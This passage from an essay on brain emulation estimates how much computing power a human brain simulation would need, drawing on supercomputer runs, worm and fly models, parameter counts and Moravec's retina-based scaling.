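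The timings for IBM and the K computer come from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes Fudan University's simulation platform. The paper gives 0.887 trillion synapses for the IBM run. The table assumes this is a misplaced decimal point, because it would mean only about 550 synapses per neuron and the title of IBM's own paper gives 1e13 synapses. The later rat model, from *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, has over a hundred times as many neurons as Blue Brain's 2015 reconstruction, but the largest point-neuron simulations have nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as the largest detailed one.

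The slowdown in IBM's simulation depends on how often the neurons fire. At an average of one spike per second, the machine took 643 seconds to simulate one second, and at ten spikes per second it would have taken almost two hours. This suggests most of the time went into delivering spikes to synapses. A Blue Gene/P of that size had a peak speed of about 5e14 FLOP/s, so in 643 seconds it could have performed 3.2e17 operations, or 36,000 for every spike that arrived at a synapse. Carlsmith's estimate allows between 1 and 100 operations per spike. The point neurons in the IBM model needed far fewer than 36,000, so most of the machine's peak capacity must have gone unused.

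Writers on this subject often cite IBM's projection that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 1e18 FLOP/s. Scaling up the peak speed of IBM's Blue Gene computer to the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex gives a similar figure, about 3e18 FLOP/s. If IBM's team made its projection this way, the figure describes how big a Blue Gene would have to be, and the model itself needs much less arithmetic.

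The K computer run shows how unreliable this kind of scaling is. The machine, which had a target speed of 1e16 FLOP/s, took 41 minutes to simulate one second of activity. Multiplying the target speed by the slowdown and scaling up to 86 billion neurons gives 1.1e21 FLOP/s, about 70 times what the IBM run gives at one spike per second. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of this kind. The firing rates may have differed, but the K computer run doesn't show that point neurons need 1e21 FLOP/s.

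For the newest and largest run, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a sustained speed of 2.44e16 FLOP/s on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and a time of about 2,900 seconds for the main computation. The paper's text does not state how much brain time was simulated. If the simulation ran ten times slower than a brain, this model would need 2.4e17 FLOP/s to run in real time, and if it ran a hundred times slower, 2.4e18.

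### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

A simulation of the mouse cortex is the most useful run for checking estimates at the level of dendrites and ion channels. Rin Kuriyama and Kaaya Akira of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo presented it with colleagues at a supercomputing conference in November 2025. The model covers 86 regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle, another member of the team, told GeekWire that each neuron is modeled as a tree of hundreds of compartments and that one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate. He said detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

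The team used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes (the individual computers that make up the machine), and Feng and colleagues cite an estimated sustained speed of 7.31e15 FLOP/s. GeekWire gives the whole machine's speed as 4.42e17 FLOP/s, so the nodes in use could have delivered about 4.05e17, and the simulation ran at 1.8 percent of that capacity. If the processors had never had to wait, the same arithmetic would have taken 0.58 seconds for each second of mouse brain activity, which is faster than real time.

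The neurons are less detailed than the number of compartments suggests. The project page of Neulite, the program that ran the simulation, identifies them as "perisomatic" models, which have their main ion channels at or around the cell body. According to the Allen Institute's *Perisomatic Single Neurons*, researchers build such a model by taking the branching shape from a real cell and searching for channel densities that reproduce the cell's recorded response to a step of current. The dendrites carry current towards the cell body but cannot fire spikes of their own. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* adds that a simplified artificial axon replaces the real one.

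The synapses are simple too. Neulite supports only one type, whose effect rises and then fades at fixed rates after each spike. Modellers who want NMDA receptors usually add a factor that depends on the local voltage, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain. The Fugaku model lacks these receptors, which made Hay and colleagues' cortical neuron so hard to imitate, and its dendrites have no active channels. A much simpler model could therefore probably reproduce its neurons' spikes. The run shows how much computing power it takes to simulate the shape of dendrites, but it omits most of the mechanisms that might make that shape matter.

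### From a mouse cortex to a human brain

The obvious extrapolation multiplies the speed of the nodes by the slowdown, divides by the number of mouse neurons, and multiplies by the number of human ones:

4.05e17 FLOP/s × 32 ÷ 9e6 × 8.6e10 ≈ 1.2e23 FLOP/s

This counts all the operations the processors could have performed while they were waiting. With the sustained speed, the calculation becomes:

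7.31e15 FLOP/s × 32 ÷ 9e6 × 8.6e10 ≈ 2.2e21 FLOP/s

The larger figure is still useful to someone buying a computer, because a machine that uses 1.8 percent of its capacity needs a peak speed of 1.2e23 FLOP/s to deliver 2.2e21 FLOP/s. But only the smaller figure can be compared with estimates that count operations.

| Estimate for a human brain | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Fugaku run, peak speed, 86 billion neurons | 1.2e23 |
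| Fugaku run, sustained speed, 86 billion neurons | 2.2e21 |
| Fugaku run, sustained speed, scaled by synapses instead of neurons | 9e20 to 9e21 |
| Fugaku run, sustained speed, 16 billion cortical neurons only | 4.2e20 |
| Direct count of the equations in Hay's neuron, 86 billion neurons | 1.1e21 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's electrophysiology level | 1e22 |
| Carlsmith's loose figure for Hay's neuron | 1e24 |

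Scaling by synapses assumes that the human brain has 1e14 to 1e15 of them, and is more accurate if the program spent most of its operations on synapses. Scaling by neurons overestimates the computation needed for cerebellar cells, which are small, and underestimates it for human cortical cells, which are large.

The sustained figure is only twice the direct count of Hay's equations, but the agreement is partly luck, because Hay's neuron has active dendrites and the mouse neurons do not. The run works out at 2.6e10 FLOP/s per neuron. If each neuron has 500 compartments and the program takes the usual 40,000 steps per second of brain time, it performed about 1,300 operations per compartment per step. The count for Hay's neuron was 510, with ten types of channel in every compartment. By the same rules of thumb, a compartment without channels should need about 90, including 60 for its share of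 the synapses.

So the program seems to have done roughly fifteen times as much arithmetic as its equations require. It may evaluate channel equations in compartments that have no channels, or the estimate of its speed may include operations whose results the processor discards. Longer time steps would increase the discrepancy. If the program really did this extra arithmetic, a more efficient one could simulate a human brain at this level of detail with about 1.5e20 FLOP/s. Neither this figure nor the one for the existing program supports an estimate of 1e24 FLOP/s.

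Arkhipov expects a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, to fit on Fugaku. Whether it fits depends on memory, and the simulation could still run slowly. In the mouse run, each node handled about 62 neurons. With a macaque brain spread over the whole machine, each would handle about 38,000, and if running time rose in proportion, simulating one second of activity would take more than five hours. By the same scaling, simulating one second of a human brain on the nodes that ran the mouse cortex would take about three and a half days, even if they had enough memory.

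Adding nodes wouldn't speed up the mouse cortex simulation much either. Fugaku has about 48 processor cores per node, so each core had only one or two neurons to simulate, and still needed up to 32 seconds for each second of brain time. To go much faster, the programmers would have to divide single neurons between cores or use processors that simulate each neuron faster. A larger machine of the same kind could simulate a larger brain at roughly the same slowdown.

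Graphics processors offer one way to divide the work of simulating a single neuron. At CNS 2026, a computational neuroscience conference held in July 2026, the Neulite developers presented a version of their software that assigns 16 parallel threads to each neuron. In a simulation of 8,192 neurons on a desktop computer, it ran 16 times faster than the version for ordinary processors. The result is encouraging, but it came from a single graphics card, which avoids the delays of communicating over a network.

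### Why memory and communication run out first

When a point neuron fires, the program looks up the few thousand neurons it connects to. For each one, the program reads the target's identity, the synaptic weight and the delay, then adds the weight to the target's input. If each of these three numbers takes four bytes, the program reads 12 bytes for each addition.

A LineShine node can perform 1.2e14 operations per second, but its fastest memory delivers only about 8e12 bytes per second. To reach its peak speed, the node would have to perform 15 operations for every byte it reads. Delivering spikes takes only one operation for every 12 bytes, which would limit the node to about 7e11 operations per second, or 0.6 percent of its peak. Updating the neurons' voltages takes more arithmetic per byte, which should raise the average speed a little. Feng and colleagues measured a speed equal to 1.1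 percent of their nodes' peak.

Memory capacity is a separate problem. Holding the whole-brain model took at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes (2,700 terabytes) of memory, or 27 bytes per synapse. In a test on a small part of the brain, Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 65 percent of its original level with a more compact index. They cut it to 22 percent by regenerating each neuron's connections from a random seed whenever the neuron fired, instead of storing the synapses. Izhikevich's early simulation had regenerated its anatomy in much the same way.

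That trick works only because the synapses never change and their weights were set at random. A brain's weights depend on what it has learned, and no short seed will reproduce them. A simulation of a particular person, or of any brain that learns, would have to store its weights.

Spikes also have to travel between nodes. In the LineShine simulation, each node ran 16 processes, or copies of the program, and each process sent spikes to about 19,000 others in messages averaging 357 bytes. A network link approaches full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. At an efficient packet size of 8 kilobytes, messages this small would use 4.4 percent of a link's capacity.

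Feng and colleagues got around this by bundling messages that were going the same way and sending them while the processors worked on something else. This was possible because a spike takes time to travel along an axon, so the program had an average of about 76 time steps to deliver each one. These changes made the whole simulation 59 to 262 percent faster than standard communication methods did. But when they spread a model of half the brain over all 18,432 nodes, each node had too little computation to keep it busy while messages were being sent, and parallel efficiency fell to 71 percent.

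Newer machines have made the imbalance worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between processors 1.4-fold. In their comparison, El Capitan, an American supercomputer of 2024, is about 42,400 times faster than Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a spiking network the size of a human brain would need 1e18 FLOP/s and 8,000 terabytes of memory. El Capitan exceeds the first figure, with 1.74e18 FLOP/s, but has only 5,400 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

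### Requirements for a fly, a mouse and a human

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated hardware requirements for two kinds of model. The simpler one has integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. In the more complex one, each neuron has five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, and the synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly with repeated use. Neither model includes the long-term learning needed to form lasting memories.

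They found that a modern graphics processor could run a worm or fly brain at either level, with memory left over. A mouse brain would probably need a small cluster of them. For a human brain, the more complex model would need a cluster close in size to xAI's Colossus, which then had 100,000 graphics processors. Colossus could in theory exceed 1e20 FLOP/s using 16-bit numbers, which carry only about three significant digits. The 2.2e21 FLOP/s extrapolated from Fugaku is about twenty times that, and detailed equations for voltage and ion channels may not tolerate such low precision throughout.

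These estimates are for a program that updates every neuron and synapse at each time step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. The usual low estimates of the brain's computing power assume an event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues find that event-driven synapses reduce the computation by several orders of magnitude, even if the program still updates the Hodgkin-Huxley neurons at every step, because synapses account for most of the computation.

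Current hardware often doesn't achieve this saving. Graphics processors work best when they apply the same operation to long rows of adjacent numbers, but spikes arrive at scattered synapses at irregular times. If many neurons fire at once, keeping track of the events can take as much computation as it saves.

Neuromorphic chips, which are designed around spikes, avoid some of these problems. Intel's Hala Point system has over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 110 synapses per neuron. The human brain has thousands per neuron, so synapses are scarce even on hardware designed for spiking networks.

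### Size and behaviour

Shuffling all the synaptic weights in one of these models would destroy anything the network had learned, but the number of synapses would stay the same, and so would the computing power needed to run it if the firing rates stayed similar. The speed and size of a run are therefore good evidence of how much computing power a given level of detail requires, but they are not evidence that this level is sufficient for thought, or even that the model is wired correctly.

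CerebroSim is close to such a shuffled brain. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each small block of tissue and how strongly to connect the blocks. Within those limits, the program drew connection weights and delays at random. The team plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic version and found steadier firing in the normal one. They acknowledge that their models' output does not yet match signals from functional brain scans. RIKEN says its human-scale simulation on Fugaku reproduced two of the rhythms of a resting brain. Reproducing these rhythms is a real test, but networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons can oscillate without being able to do any task.

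The simulated mouse cortex received no signals from the senses and performed no task. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes its activity as a resting state, and by default Neulite accepts only a constant current as input, not spikes from eyes or whiskers. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. He also cautioned that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate.

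The Fudan team came closer than the others to testing function. In 2024 they reported that their model's activity correlated highly with brain-scan signals from a resting person, and that the model responded to input in a visual task. Both results measure activity averaged over large groups of neurons, which a much coarser model needing much less computing power might also match.

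## Getting a detailed model to behave like the brain

To behave like the brain, a detailed model needs the right constants as well as enough computing power. Each mechanism in the model has its own constants, such as the density of one kind of ion channel in one stretch of dendrite, which researchers have to measure or find by trial and error. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental problem than the limits on memory and communication.

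### Counting the parameters

Even the Hodgkin-Huxley model of one patch of squid axon has 22 constants. Seven are the capacitance and, for each of the three currents, the maximum conductance and the voltage at which the current stops. The other 15 set how quickly the gates open and close at each voltage.

A rough parameter count for a layer 5 pyramidal cell can assume 640 compartments, ten channel types and 15 gates, as in the earlier estimate of the computing power the cell needs. This count adds 10,000 synapses, each with a strength, a delay and three constants for how its strength changes during rapid use.

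| Parameters of one cell | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the gates | 15 gates × 5 constants | 75 |
| Channel densities | 10 types × 640 compartments | 6,400 |
| Synapses | 10,000 synapses × 5 constants | 50,000 |
| Total | | about 56,500 |

The cell's 56,500 parameters are more than the "thousands of parameters" that Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, gives as typical for a simulated neuron and its synapses, mostly because this cell has so many synapses. If each of the 16 billion neurons in the cortex needed that many, the total would be 9e14. At four bytes each, they would take up 3.6 petabytes, which would fit in El Capitan's fast memory, but nobody has a way to measure the parameters.

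Modellers avoid most of this work by assuming that cells of the same type are alike. A 2023 atlas sorted the cells of the human brain into more than 3,000 types. If each type has one set of gate constants, and one density for each channel in each of four regions of the cell, it needs 115 numbers, or 345,000 for 3,000 types. If all synapses from one type to another share their five constants, the synapses add at most 45 million more. This cuts the number of unknowns by a factor of about 20 million, but the modeller now needs a connectome to know which cells connect and through how many synapses. The model also loses any learned differences between cells of the same type, unless the connectome shows how strong each synapse is.

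No one has mapped a whole human brain at the resolution of synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece mapped so far is about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Schons puts the present cost of reconstruction in mice at more than $1,000 per neuron. At that price, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost more than $86 trillion. The electron microscopes used for nearly all connectomes also reveal very little about receptors and ion channels, so even a perfect map would leave the channel densities unknown.

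Instead of measuring a parameter, modellers can fit it by adjusting the model until its activity matches recordings from a real brain. Fitting gets drastically harder as the number of interacting variables grows, and even a model that matches well may have the wrong values.

### Many settings for one rhythm

Prinz and colleagues' 2004 study of the crustacean stomach circuit is the standard demonstration that very different settings can produce similar rhythms. Their model had three cells and seven synapses. They gave each of these ten components five or six alternative settings and simulated every combination, 20.25 million circuits in all (5⁶ × 6⁴). About a fifth fired in the right order. Some 450,000, or 2.2 percent of the total, also kept their timing within the range measured in real lobsters.

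This makes the task easier for a modeller who only wants a working circuit. Picking settings at random from this set would succeed about once in 45 attempts, and a machine that only has to match the brain's task performance could use any settings that work.

The same result makes it harder to emulate a particular animal, because the rhythm alone is not enough to identify which of the 450,000 circuits the animal has. Differences between the circuits may show up only when conditions change. Marder's laboratory later found that the rhythms of individual crabs look alike at normal temperatures but break down in different ways when the water gets too warm.

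Averaging measurements from many animals doesn't solve the problem either. In 2002 Golowasch and colleagues took many versions of a model neuron that all fired in the same pattern, and averaged their channel conductances. A model neuron with the average conductances fired in a different pattern. Most detailed models combine measurements from many animals, so they could fail in the same way.

### The worm

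*C. elegans*, the worm that OpenWorm set out to simulate, is the best test case for what happens when computing power is not a constraint. Even if each of its 302 neurons needed as much computation as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, the whole nervous system would need about 4e12 FLOP/s, a few percent of what one V100 graphics processor can do. John White and colleagues published the worm's connectome in 1986, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Researchers have since mapped the connectomes of about ten more worms.

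A real worm crawls, reverses, follows chemical and temperature gradients, sleeps, and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm. No model does all of this. OpenWorm, which began in 2011, combines models of ion channels, neurons, muscles and the body, and its simulated worm can perform basic locomotion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals in it travel only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm cannot react to what it touches or smells. Experimenters had recorded from only a small subset of the real worm's ion channels, so the project had to fill in the rest from related channels in other species.

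BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, simulates a worm's brain, body and surroundings, with feedback between them. It represents 136 of the worm's neurons, divided into compartments less than two microns long, with 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings and assigned parameters to the others according to their function. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons matched those in recordings of live worms. The simulated worm crawls in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical, the only behaviour the team has reproduced.

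In 2024, Simeon and colleagues left out the biophysics and trained artificial neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms to predict how the activity would continue. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. They estimated, from how fast the errors fell as they added data, that predicting 180 time steps ahead instead of 20 would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

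BAAIWorm already has a great deal of biophysical detail, but it and other worm models leave out some of the ways neurons signal. Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time in living worms while recording from the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The results often differed from what the connectome would lead one to expect, because neurons also signal through chemicals released outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included any of them. Individual worms also differ in as many as 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections, which makes it risky to combine one worm's wiring with another's activity.

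Some of the failure may reflect a lack of effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and reliable ways to identify and record most of the worm's head neurons are only a few years old. The worm is also an odd animal to generalise from, since most of its neurons do not fire spikes and it relies heavily on neuropeptides. Still, researchers have had a connectome for 40 years and have more than enough computing power, but they have not produced a working model of the worm, so the lack of a connectome or of computing power cannot explain the failure.

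### The fly's taste and grooming circuits

Much simpler neurons have done surprisingly well in the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the adult fly's central brain. Each neuron has one compartment and no ion channels, and follows two equations:

20 dv/dt = g − v

5 dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage above its resting level and g is the combined input from its synapses, both in millivolts, and t is time in milliseconds. When another neuron spikes, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two if the sending neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The neuron fires when v reaches 7 millivolts. Solving the equations shows that a single incoming spike must arrive through about 160 synapses to make the neuron fire, so most neurons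 fire only when several inputs arrive close together.

The value 0.275 is the model's only free parameter. The synapse counts came from the connectome, the signs from software that identifies each neuron's transmitter in microscope images, and the other constants from earlier work on flies.

To test the model, Shiu and colleagues switched on its sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats with. The motor neuron fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection weights, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

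To test the model's predictions, they also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right for about 95 percent of the types, but always predicting no extension would have been right for 87 percent. A better sign of the model's accuracy is that it identified 10 of the 14 types that caused extension. Across all 164 predictions that the team tested, 91 percent were correct, or 84 percent excluding these 106.

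Some of the model's correct predictions were new discoveries. Researchers had thought that one class of taste neuron attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that it would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed this. In the grooming circuit, the model correctly predicted that one group of touch-sensing neurons would barely activate a cell despite having 78 synapses onto it.

The model missed the effect of a cell type called Usnea, and a follow-up experiment suggested that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model omits. It also missed a neuron that probably acts by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. Giving them some background activity could fix this second problem without adding ion channels.

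### Adding a task to the connectome

One synaptic strength for the whole brain is a crude assumption. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues let the strength vary between pairs of cell types and found the values by training the model. It covers 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Because cells of the same type share parameters, the model has only 734 free parameters. Without the connectome, the team would have had to estimate well over a million.

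The training used no recordings of neural activity. The team showed the network video clips and adjusted its 734 parameters until a small decoding network could work out from its activity how the image was moving. They then compared the network's individual neurons with results from 26 published studies. The median prediction of the ten best models was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference between brightening and darkening was known. The models also correctly predicted which cells are the first to respond selectively to the direction of motion.

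The network needed both the real wiring and training on the task to predict responses well. With the real connectome and random parameters, it predicted responses to brightening and darkening well but responses to direction poorly. Networks trained with only a coarse map of which cell types connect also made poor predictions.

The study also shows Prinz and colleagues' problem on a larger scale. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models from the same connectome on the same task, and training produced different solutions. One type of neuron prefers upward motion in real flies. It did so in one cluster of models, but preferred downward motion in another and had no preference in a third. The average task error was 5.297 in the first cluster and 5.316 in the second, a difference of less than half a percent. A modeller who judged networks only by their task error could easily choose one that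 works differently from the fly. Measuring that one type of neuron in a living fly would show which cluster matches the fly, and would also establish how two other types that feed into it respond.

These two studies suggest that a good connectome matters far more than ion channels or dendrites for predicting which neurons trigger feeding or grooming, and for detecting motion. They do not show this for learning, hunger or precise timing, which neither model includes or tests well. Most neurons in the visual model are also small enough to treat as a single electrical unit, but Lappalainen and colleagues gave one very large neuron, which spans the whole optic lobe, a separate compartment for each column of cells it serves. Human pyramidal cells are large too, and may also need more than one compartment.

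### A fly brain in a virtual body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to pieces of banana, stops to groom itself and eats, while a simulated brain flickers beside it. The chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account the company published a few days later, claims much less.

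Philip Shiu and his colleagues at Eon joined his brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body that other researchers built from X-ray scans. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model runs, and the program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. It converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom", using rules the team chose partly by hand. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. Eon also ran Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but described its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

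Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that little of the behaviour comes from the brain model. A real fly has about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord that turn commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video. Eon itself says the demonstration does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

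*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately absurd experiment in which the nervous system of the worm, which has no legs, was connected to a fly's body. The researchers routed signals from the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They left the worm's synapses unchanged and trained an artificial network to turn the activity of its motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. The combined model walked very much like a real fly.

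Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, since all the learning took place in the artificial network between the neurons and the legs. *eLife*'s editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more extensive analyses. The result means that realistic movement alone, including BAAIWorm's crawling and the movement of Eon's fly, is very weak evidence that a brain model is right. It does not undermine Shiu and colleagues' original study, in which shuffling the connections destroyed the response and experimenters checked the predictions neuron by neuron.

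### Trying to understand a microprocessor

If neuroscientists can't measure every parameter, they could try to work out what each circuit computes and program that directly. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how well neuroscientists' methods work for this on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. They chose it because engineers already know exactly how it works. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*.

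They then treated the chip as a brain. They removed transistors one at a time and noted which games still started, compared the activity of different parts, and looked for patterns in the data. Removing certain transistors stopped only one game. These transistors perform basic operations that aren't specific to that game, so calling them "*Donkey Kong* transistors" would be misleading. The analyses found real structure in the data without revealing how the chip processes information, even though Jonas and Kording could record everything and repeat any experiment.

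This gives reason to doubt that bigger recordings will show what the brain computes. The analogy between chip and brain is limited, though, because losing a single transistor can stop the chip from working, while brains tolerate the loss of individual neurons. Methods that average over many noisy cells may work better on a brain than on a chip.

The study is encouraging for emulation in one respect, which is that the simulated chip played the games correctly even though the people who reconstructed it had copied its wiring and not its design. This worked because a transistor in such a chip behaves like a simple switch, and the rule it follows is well known. Shiu and colleagues took a similar approach to the fly brain, using a guessed rule for the neurons, and it worked for some circuits. Researchers don't yet know a rule that is good enough for neurons in general.

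### The dispute over the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram thought detailed simulation could make progress without waiting for such a rule. In a 2009 lecture, he said a model of the human brain could be ready within ten years. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013, with Markram among its leaders. Schons puts its planned budget at roughly €1 billion over a decade.

In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists threatened to boycott the project in an open letter to the European Commission, and hundreds more signed later. They objected to the project's management and narrow focus, particularly after its leaders cut research on cognition from its core. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, called the goal of a large-scale simulation of the human brain "radically premature". On this view, researchers can't learn much from a model with billions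 of unmeasured parameters, because they can't tell which parts of its behaviour come from biology and which from guesses.

In *Seven Challenges for Neuroscience* (2013), Markram responded to the problem of missing data by arguing that researchers needed predictive tools to get far more information out of expensive experiments. He proposed that they find rules in a limited set of measurements, use the rules to fill in what nobody had measured, and correct the model wherever it disagreed with new experiments. He presented simulation as a way to combine results in a field that had no other means of doing so, and dismissed much of the opposition as resistance to a new method.

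The 2015 Blue Brain reconstruction of rat cortex took this approach. Its 55 shapes of neuron allow 3,025 kinds of connection, and experimenters had measured only a small fraction of them, so Markram and his colleagues placed synapses by rules, based largely on where axons and dendrites came close together. The simulated tissue reproduced several experimental results without being tuned to match them.

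Markram was right that modellers cannot measure everything. Shiu and colleagues also filled in most of their unknowns with a rule, giving all synapses the same strength. But they started from the actual wiring of a fly's brain and could check whether each neuron performed its function in a behaviour. The rat model's wiring was inferred and the model performed no behaviour, so its agreement with recorded activity was much weaker evidence that the modellers' guesses were right. After a mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015, the project changed its management and moved towards shared data and computing tools. Schons credits the effort with useful tools and data, but notes that several of the original goals were harder to reach than expected.

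### Choosing the detail by testing

Linssen and Koene propose determining how much detail a model needs by first specifying what it must be able to do. A modeller would choose tests, score versions of the model with different amounts of detail, and keep the version that comes closest to the original brain for a given budget. By this standard, a model needs a mechanism only if removing it lowers the score.

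Some of their tests compare network activity, such as firing rates, the intervals between spikes and the correlations between neurons. Others are psychological tests that people already take. In one, the subject watches a series of letters and responds whenever a letter matches the one shown a fixed number of steps earlier. An emulation of a particular person should also remember that person's past and have the same weaknesses, such as dyslexia.

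In 2020 Billeh and colleagues built a model of part of the mouse's visual cortex twice with the same connections, once with biophysically detailed neurons and once with point neurons. The two versions performed similarly when judged by firing rates, which suggests that the neurons' branching shape was unnecessary for this purpose. However, the detailed neurons had passive dendrites, like those in the later mouse simulation on Fugaku. A fairer test of dendritic computation would include NMDA receptors and dendritic spikes, and would score the network on a task that might need them.

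Linssen and Koene acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a set of tests or on passing scores, and that even a comprehensive set could miss a difference that matters. The worm-driven fly would pass behavioural tests, so validation has to rely heavily on tests of internal activity and on checks that the model responds correctly when someone silences or stimulates a neuron. After Eon's announcement, Carboncopies, the foundation where both work, called for the field to agree on definitions and measures of success before anyone makes such claims again.

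Zanichelli and colleagues would begin with animals small enough for researchers to measure nearly everything. They want researchers to measure the connectome, molecules and activity of the same individual worm, fish or fly, and its responses to perturbing single neurons. Modellers could then remove one kind of detail at a time and see which predictions fail. For mammals, the team expects researchers to map the wiring long before anyone can record from every cell. Modellers of a human brain would therefore have to infer much of its neurons' behaviour from their structure, using rules learned in the smaller animals.

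## Checking the estimates against working AI systems and physical limits

Engineers have built machines that recognise objects, translate and write software without modelling biological neurons. If such a machine does the job of one part of the brain, dividing the computing power it uses by that part's share of the brain gives an estimate for the whole. This functional estimate doesn't require knowing how much biological detail matters. Its accuracy depends on how well the machine matches the part and how closely the part resembles the rest of the brain.

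Physics provides another check, because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain runs on only about 20 watts.

### Moravec's retina

Neuroscientists understand the retina, the sheet of neurons at the back of the eye, better than almost any other neural circuit. About a million of its neurons, called ganglion cells, send axons to the brain through the optic nerve. Hans Moravec, who worked on robot vision, treated each of them as reporting edges or motion in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection. He assumed ten images per second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate images, which gives:

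1e6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 images per second = 1e9 calculations per second

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, multiplied an estimate for the retina by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's, to get 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

He had earlier used a different ratio. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 1e13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues differ too much in structure for a comparison by volume, and preferred to count neurons. Carlsmith worked out what each choice implies:

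| Basis for scaling | Brain divided by retina | Calculations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 |

The range for mass exists because Moravec says the retina weighs 0.02 grams and Rahul Sarpeshkar says it weighs 0.4 grams. Scaling by synapses makes the most sense if synapses do most of the brain's computing, as the usual low estimates assume.

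Moravec's figure for the retina is probably too low, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, adapts to a wide range of light levels, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump. The rest of the brain may also need more computation per synapse or per gram than the retina, since it learns more and has more feedback between its neurons. But Moravec thought evolution might have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival.

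### Predicting the spikes of retinal cells

Newer models of the retina try to predict what each ganglion cell sends to the brain, and they need far more computation. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network to predict how salamander ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the cells' own reliability.

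The network takes about 2e10 FLOP/s, almost all of it in layers that every cell shares. A typical experiment covers 5 to 15 cells, or about 2e9 FLOP/s per cell. If the same network covered 2,500 cells, it would use only about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell. A million ganglion cells would take 2e15 FLOP/s at the first rate and 1e13 at the second. Carlsmith uses the second, but says he doesn't have a clear idea of how many cells to assume.

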